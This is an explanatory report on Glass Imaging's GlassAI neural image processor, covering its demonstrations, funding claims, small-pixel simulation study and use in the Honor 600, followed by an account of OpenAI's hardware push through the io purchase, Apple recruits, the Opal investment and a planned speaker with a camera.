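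Li and colleagues say these networks mostly aimed to produce good pictures in general, whereas theirs also corrects the flaws of one particular lens. This distinguishes it from DeepISP and PyNET, but Chen and colleagues had already trained a system for a specific lens.

Not everyone favours a single network. The Samsung paper by Afifi and colleagues keeps separate neural modules, which engineers can inspect and adjust one at a time. But other companies have moved in the same direction as Glass Imaging. Chips&Media and Visionary.ai announced what they called the world's first fully AI-based ISP shortly before the CES trade fair in January 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Chips&Media and Visionary.ai Introduce First Fully AI-Driven Image Signal Processor*. DeepISP came earlier, so the claim to be first is doubtful, at least if research systems count.

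### One network per camera model

Each network corrects a particular lens, so the company must train again for every new one, which Attar acknowledges is the method's drawback. A phone with four cameras needs at least four networks. Attar told PetaPixel in 2023 that the company trained for low light, bright light and zoom on each camera, so such a phone could need as many as twelve.

The founders' answer is to automate the process. Someone spends 20 to 30 minutes setting up the phone in the laboratory, and robots then work unattended. Training takes between a few hours and two days on Nvidia processors. Attar told CXOTalk that a job started on Monday can finish by Thursday, and that the company could run thousands of projects at once. Aggarwal's later slides give one to two weeks per device.

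By contrast, Attar said, hundreds or thousands of people at a large manufacturer spend up to six months tuning a new phone's pictures. The comparison somewhat overstates GlassAI's advantage, because tuning includes the colours and tones that Glass Imaging usually leaves to its customers. Even so, two weeks would fit easily between the first hardware prototypes and a phone's launch.

Attar didn't disclose GlassAI's price, but he said it was about a tenth of what it would cost to get the same improvement from better hardware. He put the hardware cost at several tens of dollars per phone, which suggests that GlassAI cost a few dollars per phone.

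Automation doesn't account for differences between phones of the same model. Factories can't make every lens exactly alike, so a network that corrects the measured phone very precisely may make small errors when correcting another. Li and colleagues leave this variation to future work.

### The demonstrations

The first comparison, in November 2023, used the 5x telephoto camera of the iPhone 15 Pro Max. Glass Imaging put Apple's finished pictures beside its own versions of the same shots, which had more detail and stronger colours. Glass Imaging took the pictures, processed them and chose which to publish, and it gave no measurements.

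Glass Imaging sent its software to DXOMARK, a French company that scores cameras, which tested it on a Motorola Edge 40 Pro in February 2024. GlassAI added 50 points to the phone's telephoto score and lifted it into the top 15 in DXOMARK's database, according to PetaPixel's *Google Ventures Backs Company Making Smartphones as Good as 'Real' Cameras* (2024). The score nearly doubled, so it must have started slightly above 50. DXOMARK's chief executive, Frédéric Guichard, confirmed that the software had significantly improved the telephoto pictures and reduced noise indoors and outdoors.

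DXOMARK's review of the standard phone had named zoom as the area with the most room for improvement and called pictures at 100 mm and beyond "pretty much unusable". The telephoto lens is equivalent to only 50 mm, so zooming to 100 mm leaves a quarter of its 12 megapixels. A phone with better original software would probably have gained less.

The Motorola also has unusually large telephoto pixels, at 1.22 µm, behind an F/1.6 lens. In the same exposure, each pixel receives about 12 times as much light as one in the Honor Magic8 Pro's telephoto camera. The test is therefore good evidence that GlassAI can improve a poorly processed camera, but little evidence of how it performs with pixels half that size.

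DXOMARK calls itself independent, but it also does business with manufacturers. It tests their products during development and sells them complete laboratories, according to its entry in the exhibitor list of MWC Barcelona, the phone industry's trade fair.

PetaPixel's staff saw a less controlled test when they visited the company in 2024. A DJI drone photographed them outside the building, and Glass Imaging processed the RAW file. In *This is What Makes Glass Imaging’s Groundbreaking Photo Enhancing Tech Different*, the reporter called the recovered detail astounding and concluded that the wrinkles on faces and the bumps on the roof were real. The company couldn't have prepared that picture in advance, but the reporter judged the detail by eye.

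In October 2024, GlassAI ran live at a Qualcomm event in Hawaii. It processed bursts of images from a Qualcomm test phone with the new Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, and the presenters compared the results with photos from a standard iPhone 16 Pro Max, according to PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging’s Incredible AI Tech Transforms Smartphone Image Quality*. The demonstration showed that the software worked on a chip that phone makers could buy. The comparison was a poor test of picture quality because the two phones had different cameras and Qualcomm was promoting its chip.

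The company later showed live video on the next generation of the chip, according to its *GlassAI Enables Real-Time RAW Video Processing on Snapdragon® 8 Elite* (2026). Video is more demanding because, at 30 frames per second, the phone has only 33 milliseconds to process each frame. At the speed Attar gave in 2023, even a two-megapixel frame would have taken about 83 milliseconds.

### Two funding rounds and the "10×" claim

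Glass Imaging announced $9.3 million in further seed funding along with the DXOMARK result. Google Ventures led the round, joined by Future Ventures, Abstract Ventures and LDV Capital. On 12 May 2025, the company announced a $20 million round led by the software investor Insight Partners. Google Ventures, Future Ventures and Abstract Ventures invested again. Praveen Akkiraju of Insight joined the board, and his colleague Jonah Waldman became an observer, according to PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging Raises $20 Million Funding Round to Expand AI Imaging Tech*. With the original $2.2 million, the rounds total $31.5 million, which rounds to the $32 million in Aggarwal's slides.

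The investors were funding a product that had not yet shipped in a phone. Attar had expected GlassAI in some models in 2024, but in the CXOTalk interview in early 2025, Bishop was still saying "wait till we're shipping". The Honor 600 did not arrive until 2026.

Image Sensors World's *Glass Imaging raises $20mn* (2025) reproduces the press release for the 2025 funding round, which says that GlassAI can "boost camera performance 10x" but doesn't specify what improves tenfold. A tenfold gain would mean something different for resolution, noise and sensitivity. For example, reducing noise to a tenth by averaging would take 100 frames.

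The "up to 10x" figure is also older than GlassAI. In March 2022, Attar told LDV Capital that the camera with the anamorphic lens improved image quality "up to 10x". He said that lens collected nine times as much light, whereas GlassAI can't increase the light an existing lens collects.

The available measurements are lower than the press release's "10×". DXOMARK's telephoto score nearly doubled, but a score isn't a physical quantity, so multiples of it mean little. In the company's own simulations from 2026, resolution rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3 at the smallest pixel size. Counted both horizontally and vertically, that would be six to nine times as many distinguishable points in a picture. This may be the most generous reading of "10×", but the press release contains no such calculation and the simulations came a year later, so the figure is best treated as advertising.

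### Recovered or invented detail

The same press release includes a promise of "no hallucinations". Attar was more careful when he told CXOTalk that demosaicing is itself a guess, so every colour camera makes up information on a small scale. He called the boundary between this and generating a picture "totally a gray area".

Attar distinguishes interpolation from generation by the size of the area filled in. He counts filling in a few pixels as interpolation and replacing 100 × 100 pixels with a plausible flower as generation. He showed distant lettering photographed with an iPhone 16 Pro Max. He estimated that the invented shapes in Apple's version were four to ten pixels long. GlassAI's version was smudged, but he estimated its invented details at one or two pixels.

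Size is a poor guide for small print, however, because two wrong pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 when the digit is only six pixels tall. A more useful test is whether the RAW data determine the detail. If two different scenes would give the same RAW data, apart from noise, no software can determine from the data which one the camera photographed. If a network shows one of them anyway, the choice between them comes from its training pictures.

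In such a case, a network's output depends on how its makers score it during training. Suppose that a pixel should be either 100 or 200 and that the data fit both equally well. If the network is scored on squared error, an output of 150 gives an error of 50² = 2,500 either way. An output of 200 gives an error of 0 half the time and 100² = 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. The network will therefore learn to output 150, and uncertain texture will come out as smooth grey. A network scored on how realistic its pictures look would tend to output 100 or 200, giving crisp texture that is wrong half the time.

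GlassAI seems to lean towards smoothing an area when its detail is uncertain. Li and colleagues say they train it not to invent features beyond the detectable signal, and that single frames in low light lose some detail as a result. In the interview, the host Michael Krigsman noticed that a towel on a distant balcony looked plasticky after processing. Bishop replied that the picture contained no texture there to recover.

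Attar also suggested checking by photographing a business card on a wall, then walking up to the card to read it. The card should carry random letters and patterns, because a network that has learned what words and fabrics usually look like could otherwise invent the right detail instead of recovering it. The photo has to be compared with the card point by point, because a score for the total amount of fine texture would also count invented texture.

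Photographing two cards that differ in one fine detail would make the test stricter. If the processed pictures differ in the same way as the cards, the detail came through the lens, but if both show the same crisp detail, at least one of them is wrong. Stripes finer than the diffraction limit, about 700 cycles/mm for an F/2.6 lens in green light, could serve as a control, because any that appeared in the result would have been added by the processing.

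Another check needs only the original file. An engineer can apply the lens's measured blur and the sensor's colour mosaic to the finished picture and compare the result with the RAW data. A difference larger than the noise means the software has produced a picture that is inconsistent with what the sensor recorded. A match is weaker evidence that the picture is accurate, because the blurring removes invented detail that is too fine for the lens to resolve.

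Of the demonstrations up to 2025, DXOMARK's came closest to such a test. Its testers compare zoom pictures with a reference and measure charts in the laboratory. But the published telephoto score combines detail with noise and other qualities, so a gain of 50 points doesn't show how much of the new detail was real.

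## January to June 2026: the small-pixel study and the first phone on sale

In June 2026 Li and colleagues published a simulation that tests whether smaller pixels still add detail once the lens has become the limit. All seven authors, including both founders, work at Glass Imaging. Restored photographs are usually hard to check because there is no perfect picture of the scene to compare them with, but a simulation starts from one, so every error in the result can be measured.

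### Five simulated cameras

The study compares five telephoto cameras with the same focal length and sensor size but different pixel sizes, from 0.75 µm down to 0.35 µm. As the pixels shrink, the aperture widens from F/3.55 to F/1.66. The light per pixel depends on (pitch ÷ F-number)², so it stays the same. The diffraction spot also stays the same width in pixels, at a little over six. But the smaller pixels sample the picture more finely, and the wider aperture admits more rays at the rim of the lens, which the lens focuses badly.

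Manufacturers keep their lens designs secret, so Li and colleagues used a stand-in wavefront, a map of how far the light leaving the lens deviates from its ideal shape at each point of the aperture. They based the map on measurements of real phone cameras and adjusted it by hand to resemble a modern folded telephoto lens. All five cameras use the same map. A narrow aperture uses only the middle of it, while a wide one also includes the outer parts, where the deviations are largest.

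The program uses this map to calculate the PSF at 51 wavelengths and combines the results according to the sensor's sensitivity to each colour. It then adds the distortion from microlenses that four pixels share, the colour filter array with its blocks of four by four pixels, and finally noise. In the main test, the signal is 35 decibels above the noise, so the noise is about 1.8% of the signal. That corresponds to roughly 3,200 photons per pixel by the square-root rule.

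The team trained one network for each camera on more than 11,000 pairs of RAW images and clean pictures, and tested it on 159 images not used in training. All five networks have the same structure and number of weights, so network size can't explain differences between the cameras. The team also ran the same RAW images through a traditional ISP, which fills in missing colours by simple averaging, adjusts colour and tone, filters noise (more strongly in the colours than in the brightness) and ends with a light unsharp mask.

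### Did the traditional ISP stall?

To find the MTF50, the team ran increasingly fine striped patterns through each simulated camera and ISP and compared the contrast of the output with that of the input. The folded lens blurs differently horizontally and vertically, so each camera has a value for each direction, in cycles/mm.

| Pitch (µm) | F-number | Horizontal, traditional | Horizontal, neural | Ratio | Vertical, traditional | Vertical, neural | Ratio |
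|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.55 | 163 | 482 | 3.0 | 159 | 477 | 3.0 |
| 0.65 | 3.07 | 177 | 527 | 3.0 | 162 | 547 | 3.4 |
| 0.55 | 2.60 | 191 | 552 | 2.9 | 175 | 633 | 3.6 |
| 0.45 | 2.13 | 210 | 553 | 2.6 | 196 | 669 | 3.4 |
| 0.35 | 1.66 | 244 | 603 | 2.5 | 248 | 745 | 3.0 |

The neural ISP resolves at least two and a half times as much detail as the traditional one at every pixel size. Rao, one of the paper's authors, told PetaPixel that neural restoration had improved resolution by over 50% as the pixels shrank, while a traditional ISP "largely stalled".

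The table contradicts the second half of that claim. From the largest pixels to the smallest, vertical resolution rose by 56% with both the neural and the traditional ISP. Horizontal resolution rose by 25% with the neural ISP and by 50% with the traditional one.

A weaker version of the claim holds, because the absolute gap between the two methods grew overall as pixels shrank. The same percentage lead is a larger gap when resolution is higher, so the vertical gap widened from 318 to 497 cycles/mm. The horizontal gap grew from 319 to 361 cycles/mm at a pitch of 0.55 µm and was still 358 at 0.35 µm. As a ratio, the horizontal lead shrank, and the vertical lead peaked in the middle and ended where it began. The results are a good argument for correcting lens blur at any of these pixel sizes. They are a weaker argument for the paper's thesis that the need grows as pixels shrink, because the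 neural ISP was already three times as sharp at 0.75 µm.

The stripe test probably overstates how well the network handles irregular detail. At F/3.55, diffraction removes all contrast in green light beyond about 510 cycles/mm, yet the neural ISP still keeps half the contrast at 482. Even a flawless lens would pass less than 2% of the contrast there, so the network has to amplify what is left about 30 times. Blue light has a higher limit, which helps somewhat. The repetition also helps. The network combines information from an area at least 150 pixels wide, which holds more than 50 of these stripes, and it can average the noise over all of them. An eyelash or a letter doesn't repeat, so the comparison on the 159 pictures is more informative for that kind of detail.

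### Two scores for whole pictures

The first score, MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), compares small patches of the result and the perfect picture by brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark. It combines comparisons at full size and several reduced sizes into one number. Identical pictures score 1.

Suppose the true pixel values are 90, 110, 90, 110. One ISP outputs 100, 100, 100, 100 and another outputs 100, 120, 100, 120. Both have the same squared error because they are off by 10 at every pixel, but the first has lost the stripes while the second has only made them brighter. Structural similarity, measured at a single size with the usual settings, is about 0.4 for the first and above 0.99 for the second.

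LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both pictures into a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Its developers weighted those responses to match people's judgements about which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0, and lower is better. LPIPS penalises blur heavily, but crisp texture with the wrong details can score better than a blurred version of the right texture, so a good score is poor evidence that an ISP has not invented detail.

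As the pixels shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 µm, the neural ISP's MS-SSIM rose from 0.957 to 0.979, and the traditional ISP's rose from 0.871 to 0.901. The gap to the maximum score of 1 halved for the neural ISP and fell by about a quarter for the traditional one. LPIPS improved by 38% with the neural ISP, from 0.244 to 0.151, and by only 10% with the traditional one, from 0.356 to 0.321. Rao's phrase "largely stalled" referred to resolution, but it also fairly describes the traditional ISP's LPIPS result.

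Even a flat LPIPS score reflects some progress, because the ISP's output is being compared with a more detailed reference as pixels shrink. Li and colleagues render the perfect reference picture on each camera's own pixel grid, so the one at 0.35 µm has 4.6 times as many pixels as the one at 0.75 µm.

### The same aperture for every pixel size

Because a phone maker might change the sensor and keep the lens, Li and colleagues repeated the test with all five cameras at F/2.6. The diffraction spot grows from under 5 pixels to 10 as the pixels shrink. The neural ISP's LPIPS still improved by a third, from 0.249 to 0.168, so most of its gain in the main test came from the finer sampling rather than the wider aperture.

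The figures for the traditional ISP show a milder effect than Li and colleagues describe when they write that it degrades more severely under these conditions. Its LPIPS improved from 0.380 to 0.347 at a pitch of 0.55 µm, then slipped back to 0.374, which is still marginally better than at the start. Its MS-SSIM rose from 0.857 to 0.885. They give no MTF50 values for this test. How they treated noise is also unclear, because all the results are labelled 35 decibels even though, behind a fixed aperture, a 0.35 µm pixel receives only 22% as much light as a 0.75 µm pixel.

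The fixed-aperture result matters because telephoto lenses with wide apertures are hard to fit into a phone. Li and colleagues argue that widening the aperture leaves the module's length unchanged, so the designs remain plausible. But the width is a problem. The Honor Magic8 Pro's telephoto lens is equivalent to 85 mm on a full-frame camera, which works out to a real focal length of about 22 mm. At F/1.66 it would need an opening 13.5 mm across, up from 8.6 mm at its current F/2.6. In a folded module, one side of that opening has to fit within the phone's thickness, typically around 8 mm plus the camera bump.

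### Ten frames in low light

For the low-light test, the team used the smallest pixels and reduced the signal to 15 decibels above the noise, a level typical of a dark room or twilight. At that level, the noise is about 18% of the signal, which corresponds to about 32 photons per pixel. Each ISP processed either one frame or a burst of ten. The traditional ISP merged its burst by averaging the frames.

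The team also tested two burst-processing networks from other researchers, Burstormer and BurstM. Both had been trained on images from sensors with the ordinary two-by-two colour pattern, so the team added a small input stage that converts the four-by-four blocks, and trained only that stage on its own data.

| ISP | Frames | Horizontal MTF50 | Vertical MTF50 | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
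| Traditional | 1 | 206 | 199 | 0.864 | 0.482 |
| Traditional | 10 | 193 | 198 | 0.878 | 0.414 |
| Neural | 1 | 509 | 655 | 0.954 | 0.225 |
| Neural | 10 | 621 | 688 | 0.972 | 0.171 |
| Burstormer, new input stage | 10 | 275 | 285 | 0.923 | 0.368 |
| BurstM, new input stage | 10 | 241 | 254 | 0.910 | 0.374 |

With ten frames, the neural ISP came close to its own single-frame result in bright light (603 and 745 cycles/mm) and slightly exceeded it horizontally. This is better than noise reduction alone would suggest, because averaging ten frames cuts noise to about a third, a gain of 10 decibels, and leaves the burst 10 decibels short of the bright-light test. Small shifts between the frames may also have helped.

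The traditional ISP gained no resolution from the extra frames. Li and colleagues conclude that lens blur limits it, not noise, and for this particular ISP that is convincing. But conventional deconvolution is more practical on a merged burst, because there is less noise to amplify. The ISP in the test has no deconvolution step, so it could not turn the cleaner signal into detail.

### How fair is the comparison?

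The study's main weakness is that its traditional ISP had no deconvolution step. The neural ISP not only used a neural network but had also learned the lens's PSF, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The paper mentions that Schuler and colleagues had published a method for correcting aberrations with measured PSFs in 2011. Testing a third, non-neural ISP with careful demosaicing, burst merging and deconvolution from the known PSF would have shown how much of the threefold lead requires a neural network.

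Li and colleagues defend their choice of the traditional ISP as a baseline by calling it representative of conventional hardware. They also note that separate deconvolution amplifies noise and that stronger filtering causes artefacts. These are good reasons to expect the neural ISP to outperform a stronger baseline, but they don't establish by how much.

The simple demosaicing also puts the traditional ISP at a disadvantage, because averaging neighbours works much worse with four-by-four-pixel colour blocks than with the ordinary pattern. On a test chart with Latin and Chinese characters, the traditional ISP produced essentially unreadable text at every pixel size, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to demosaicing errors. Phones on sale can do better. Honor advertises an AI step, E2E AI Remosaic, for rearranging the colour blocks, according to JC Magazine's *La Serie HONOR 600 eleva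 la experiencia fotográfica con IA*.

The test of Burstormer and BurstM has a similar gap. The new input stage accounts for only about 0.22 million of Burstormer's 3.4 million weights, and the rest stayed as its developers had published them. Li and colleagues say that this isolates the effect of a suitable input. They also conclude that training for a specific camera matters more than the size of the network, since BurstM has three times as many weights as theirs. The results show that a general-purpose network transfers badly to an unfamiliar sensor and lens. They don't show whether Burstormer would match GlassAI after full training on the same data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that adapting only the input leaves substantial performance unused. Even if Burstormer did match it, GlassAI would need less computation, at 1.1 trillion multiplications and additions per megapixel for a burst,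 against 15.5 trillion for Burstormer.

The study opened the lens wider to reach F/1.66, but a lens designer would also adapt it, which would reduce blur. Li and colleagues therefore think their test somewhat understates how well small pixels perform, and expect that a better lens would modestly narrow the gap between the two ISPs. Other simplifications favour the smallest pixels. The simulation leaves out light that leaks between neighbouring pixels and diffraction at each pixel's opening, and it assumes that tiny pixels convert light into charge as efficiently as larger ones.

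Li and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same simulated lens, with an identical PSF, so the results don't cover differences between individual phones. They also leave movement during a burst to future work.

### A phone without a telephoto lens

The first phone with GlassAI, the Honor 600, went on sale before the paper appeared. It came out on 22 April 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Honor 600*, and reached Britain on 7 May at £549.99, according to TechRadar's *An impressive phone that punches above its price*. The mid-range phone has a 200-megapixel main camera and an ultra-wide camera but no telephoto, so it zooms by cropping the main camera's picture, which GlassAI then processes.

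The main camera's pixels are 0.56 µm wide. In ordinary pictures the phone bins them, which means that it combines each block of four by four pixels into one larger pixel of 2.24 µm. Each block lies under a single colour filter, so binning also restores the ordinary colour pattern. Adding up 16 pixels collects 16 times as much light and reduces the relative noise to a quarter. The cost is resolution, since 200 megapixels become 12.5. Zooming in uses up this reserve:

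| Zoom | Equivalent focal length (mm) | Sensor pixels in the crop (millions) | Sensor pixels per pixel of a 12.5-megapixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 27 | 200 | 16 |
| 2× | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| 4× | 108 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 8× | 216 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| 30× | 810 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At 4×, the phone has no spare pixels left. This is why its specifications, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI without the hype*, list 4× "lossless" zoom and up to 30× digital zoom. The zoom is lossless only in the number of pixels. At F/1.9, the diffraction spot of a perfect lens is about 4.5 of these pixels wide, and at 4× the software can no longer hide that blur by binning and must also fill in colours across whole blocks. GlassAI should handle both lens blur and coarse colour sampling better than a traditional ISP.

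Rao told PetaPixel that the simulation's range includes the Honor 600's pixel size. In the row closest to that size, the neural ISP resolves about three times as much detail as the traditional one. That figure doesn't apply directly to the phone, because the study simulated a telephoto lens at F/2.6, while the Honor 600 crops the image from a wide-angle lens at F/1.9.

Processing also cannot replace the light that a telephoto lens would have collected. The Honor Magic8 Pro's telephoto camera has a sensor of the same nominal size as the Honor 600's main sensor. To match the telephoto camera's 85 mm view, the Honor 600 has to zoom to about 3.1×, which uses only a tenth of its sensor's area. The Honor 600's wider aperture makes up for some of this, but the Magic8 Pro still collects about five times as much light from the same scene.

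### What reviewers found

Most reviewers put the limit of good zoom pictures near 4×, where the spare pixels run out. TechRadar called the zoom a highlight and found balcony railings and stonework in Bath crisp at 4×. BGR's *Honor 600 Review* found pictures sharp up to 4× or 5× in decent light, and Schmidt (2026), in *Honor 600*, found them usable up to about 4×.

Other reviewers were less impressed with the zoom. Altmeyer (2026) found in *HONOR 600 review* that it worked surprisingly well at 2×, but that quality fell quickly beyond that. Pinoy Techno Guide considered 4× good enough for casual pictures, though visibly softer than 2×. Expert Reviews called zoom photography "fairly rudimentary" and advised against going much past 10×.

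In low light, BGR's reviewer saw quality drop significantly beyond 3× or 4×, as would be expected from the light lost to cropping. The reviewer concluded that the zoom can't compete with a real periscope lens.

Beyond 4×, some of the detail appears to come from the software. Technobaboy's *HONOR 600 review* (2026) describes a "painting" effect, as if the AI were guessing at textures it could no longer make out. Between 8× and 12×, TechRadar's reviewer noticed that the phone straightened wobbly lines and enhanced blurry textures. At 8×, the sensor supplies one reading for every four pixels of a 12.5-megapixel picture, and each reading covers only one colour, so most of the values have to come from somewhere else. Rao had told PetaPixel that GlassAI avoids the look of software "guessing at detail". His claim may be compatible with the reviews, because Honor has its own zoom software, AI Super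 Zoom 2.0, and neither company has explained where GlassAI ends and Honor's processing begins. The same uncertainty applies to the halos that Technobaboy saw around fine edges.

None of these reviewers mentioned GlassAI when judging the zoom, and none could switch it off, so their reviews are evidence about the phone as a whole. The previous model, the Honor 400, would make a better comparison because it has exactly the same camera specifications, according to YugaTech's *HONOR 600 Review*. Photographing one test chart at 4× with both phones would show how much the processing had improved, though not which company's software was responsible. The reviewer at Expert Reviews, who compared the two models throughout, said the cameras were the only area that had not improved. That judgement was mainly about the hardware, but a threefold gain in zoom resolution would have been hard to overlook.

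Attar had presented GlassAI as a much cheaper route to better pictures than extra hardware. By July, however, the Honor 600 cost £399 in Britain, and Expert Reviews pointed out that the Nothing Phone (4a) Pro, which has a telephoto camera, sold for £379. BGR rated Nothing's phone cameras a step ahead of Honor's. Leaving out the telephoto lens may make more sense in very thin or folding phones, where the module's size matters more than its price.

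### From photographs to video

On 26 January 2026, after a live demonstration on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, Glass Imaging announced that its software for RAW video was ready for production. The company says the network processes RAW data frame by frame and outputs finished video, including noise reduction and sharpening. A caption gives the format as 4K at 30 frames per second. One demonstration compares a 2× optical zoom camera running GlassAI with a 3× optical zoom camera. The company says the GlassAI version shows more detail, but it published no measurements.

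At 0.9 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel, the network from the small-pixel study would be far too slow for this. A 4K frame measures 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or 8.3 megapixels:

0.9 trillion × 8.3 ≈ 7.5 trillion per frame

7.5 trillion × 30 ≈ 220 trillion per second

Such video has about ten times as many pixels per second as GlassAI processed on an iPhone in 2023. If a phone's NPU could sustain, say, 20 trillion multiply-adds per second, it would have 0.67 trillion available for each frame, or 0.08 trillion per megapixel. The video network could then use only about a tenth as much calculation per megapixel as the full network. The same chip would take 0.6 seconds to run the full network on a 12.5-megapixel photograph, which is acceptable because the phone can finish the picture in the background.

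The engineers' remarks in the announcement suggest where some of the savings come from. Laurent Gudemann said the team had tailored its training to the chip instead of using a generic network, and Rao said real-time video had required a new approach to moving data around the chip. Neither method removes the need for a lighter network. Processing each frame separately can also cause flicker, because the noise changes between frames and the restored texture can differ slightly as a result. Glass Imaging promises consistent results from frame to frame, but it has not disclosed the size of the video network. With a tenth of the calculation, that network would presumably recover less detail than the one in the study.

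## May 2025 to August 2026: OpenAI builds a hardware business

While Glass Imaging was adapting its software to other companies' phones, OpenAI was assembling a team to build its own devices. OpenAI's products had always run on other companies' hardware, so it had little reason to employ lens experts. That began to change when it bought io Products, a year-old startup founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and three other Apple veterans.

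### The io purchase

Ive and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began working together in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman sought a multibillion-dollar investment for the venture from Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, and that this outside fundraising annoyed some members of OpenAI's board. In 2024 Ive founded io with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Hankey had succeeded Ive as head of design at Apple. Tan had spent 25 years at Apple and overseen the design of several of its main products.

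OpenAI announced its purchase of io on 21 May 2025, valuing the whole company at almost $6.5 billion. OpenAI had held 23% since late 2024, so it paid about $5 billion for the rest, according to Engadget's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's design startup for $6.5 billion*. It paid in its own stock. Waters (2025), in *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push*, puts OpenAI's value then at about $300 billion, so the purchase diluted its shareholders by around 1.7%.

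Buying io added about 55 people to OpenAI's roughly 5,000 employees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sees visions of Jony Ive* (2025). The valuation comes to nearly $120 million per new employee. Since io had no products on sale, OpenAI was paying for the team and its unfinished designs.

Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest outside shareholders, had also put about $30 million into io the year before, Mascarenhas and Kruppa reported in *OpenAI’s $6.5 Billion Deal to Boost Returns for Ive’s Backers*. OpenAI said Altman held no equity in io.

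The merger closed on 9 July 2025. Cannon, Hankey and Tan became OpenAI employees, but Ive did not. He works through LoveFrom, his design studio of 50 to 60 people, which remains independent. LoveFrom has taken over design across OpenAI, including its software. It kept clients such as Ferrari and Airbnb but agreed not to add large new ones. OpenAI first put Peter Welinder, a vice president of product, in charge of the hardware effort, and Tan later became chief hardware officer.

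In *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, Forlini and Herrera (2026) see a risk in this arrangement because several organisations with different habits have a say in each product. The hardware group also works in io's old building in San Francisco, across town from OpenAI's headquarters.

### Recruits and suppliers from Apple

The team had more than 200 people by February 2026, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera*, which relays a report by the technology news site The Information. By July it had more than 400, according to Forlini and Herrera.

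The number of former Apple employees at OpenAI is also "more than 400", according to the trade-secret lawsuit Apple filed in July 2026, but that figure covers the whole company. The two groups must overlap a good deal, but they are not the same, and the match between the figures may be a coincidence.

The recruits include Paul Meade, who led Apple's Vision Pro headset group, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). The headset relies heavily on cameras to show wearers their surroundings and to track their hands and eyes. Apple responded to the departures by offering its iPhone product designers retention bonuses of up to $400,000 in stock.

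OpenAI also approached Apple's suppliers. *OpenAI reportedly poaching Apple talent to build first consumer device*, published by Tom's Hardware in autumn 2025, named two Chinese manufacturers, Luxshare and Goertek. OpenAI had asked Goertek, which makes parts for Apple's HomePod speakers, about speaker modules for its first product.

### When OpenAI invested in Opal

Before it bought io, OpenAI had invested in Opal, a small San Francisco company that made expensive webcams. Altman was an early customer. In 2022 his team visited to ask whether Opal's cameras could run Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, to put live subtitles on video calls.

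Reports of the investment in Opal date it almost two years apart. On 7 August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's startup fund was leading a $60 million round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly leads $60M round for webcam startup Opal* (2024), published the same day, says only that OpenAI was expected to lead it. But in June 2026, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI makes its next hardware move with Opal Electronics* treated the investment as new.

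WIRED's *Flush With Cash From OpenAI, Opal Is Making an AI-Powered Audio Gadget* reports that the deal closed in the first quarter of 2025, which is the best-supported date. The 2024 articles therefore describe a deal still in progress. The June 2026 articles appeared around the time Opal renamed itself Opal Electronics, which probably made the earlier funding look new. The amount is less certain, because WIRED gives $40 million. The round may have shrunk, or $40 million may have been OpenAI's share of it. Opal declined to comment and OpenAI did not reply.

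OpenAI's investment in Opal brought it no camera technology of its own. The original plan was to develop webcams as creative tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leads $60M investment in Opal to develop AI-powered webcams*. Opal has since decided to retire its webcams and make an audio device, which may also run models from OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is Opal's largest shareholder but has no rights to its designs, according to WIRED's unnamed source.

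### A speaker with a camera

OpenAI has mostly said what its first consumer device is not. In 2025, the company iyO sued OpenAI and io over the io name, and filings in that case established that the device was neither a wearable nor an in-ear product. In August 2026, in its motion to dismiss Apple's lawsuit, OpenAI described its work as "entirely new and different from anything at Apple". The known details of the device's form, camera and price come from unnamed sources.

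The Information reported in February 2026 that the device would be a speaker with a camera, priced at $200 to $300, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) and ChannelNews. On 14 July, Bloomberg added that it would have no screen and would run on a rechargeable battery, so an owner could carry it from room to room. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) quotes the main passages of Bloomberg's report. OpenAI's staff reportedly call the device a computer built for AI, not a speaker.

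A second Bloomberg report, on 6 August, described a doughnut-shaped metal device the size of a hockey puck, about 7.6 cm across and 2.5 cm thick. The report gave a likely price of $300 to $400 and a launch date of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026).

The speaker's oddest feature is a set of parts that move by themselves. They are meant to make the device seem alive, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), the movement also shows that the speaker is responding, since it has no screen. Lights show when it is listening.

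The first of the camera's two reported uses is to give the software context. An ordinary smart speaker picks up only sound, so a cook who wants a recipe suggestion has to name the ingredients. With a camera, the software could identify objects on the counter. It would combine the images with the conversation in the room and with personal information such as the owner's emails.

The other use is recognising faces to approve purchases, which ChannelNews compares to Apple's Face ID. Face ID projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape, so a printed photograph does not fool it. An ordinary colour camera does not measure depth this way, and it is unclear whether the speaker would have the extra parts needed to do so.

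The camera is among the safer details, since The Information and Bloomberg both reported it, five months apart. Face recognition appears only in the February report. The price is uncertain because it rose by $100 between the two outlets' reports, and OpenAI can change it until the day of the launch. The shape is probably settled, because a source told Forlini and Herrera in July that the design was final.

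### A phone built around an agent

The speaker would be one of about five products in development, and Bloomberg's sources say OpenAI eventually wants a mobile device that could replace the smartphone. In April 2026 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows electronics suppliers, was more specific, describing a phone on which an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user) would replace separate apps.

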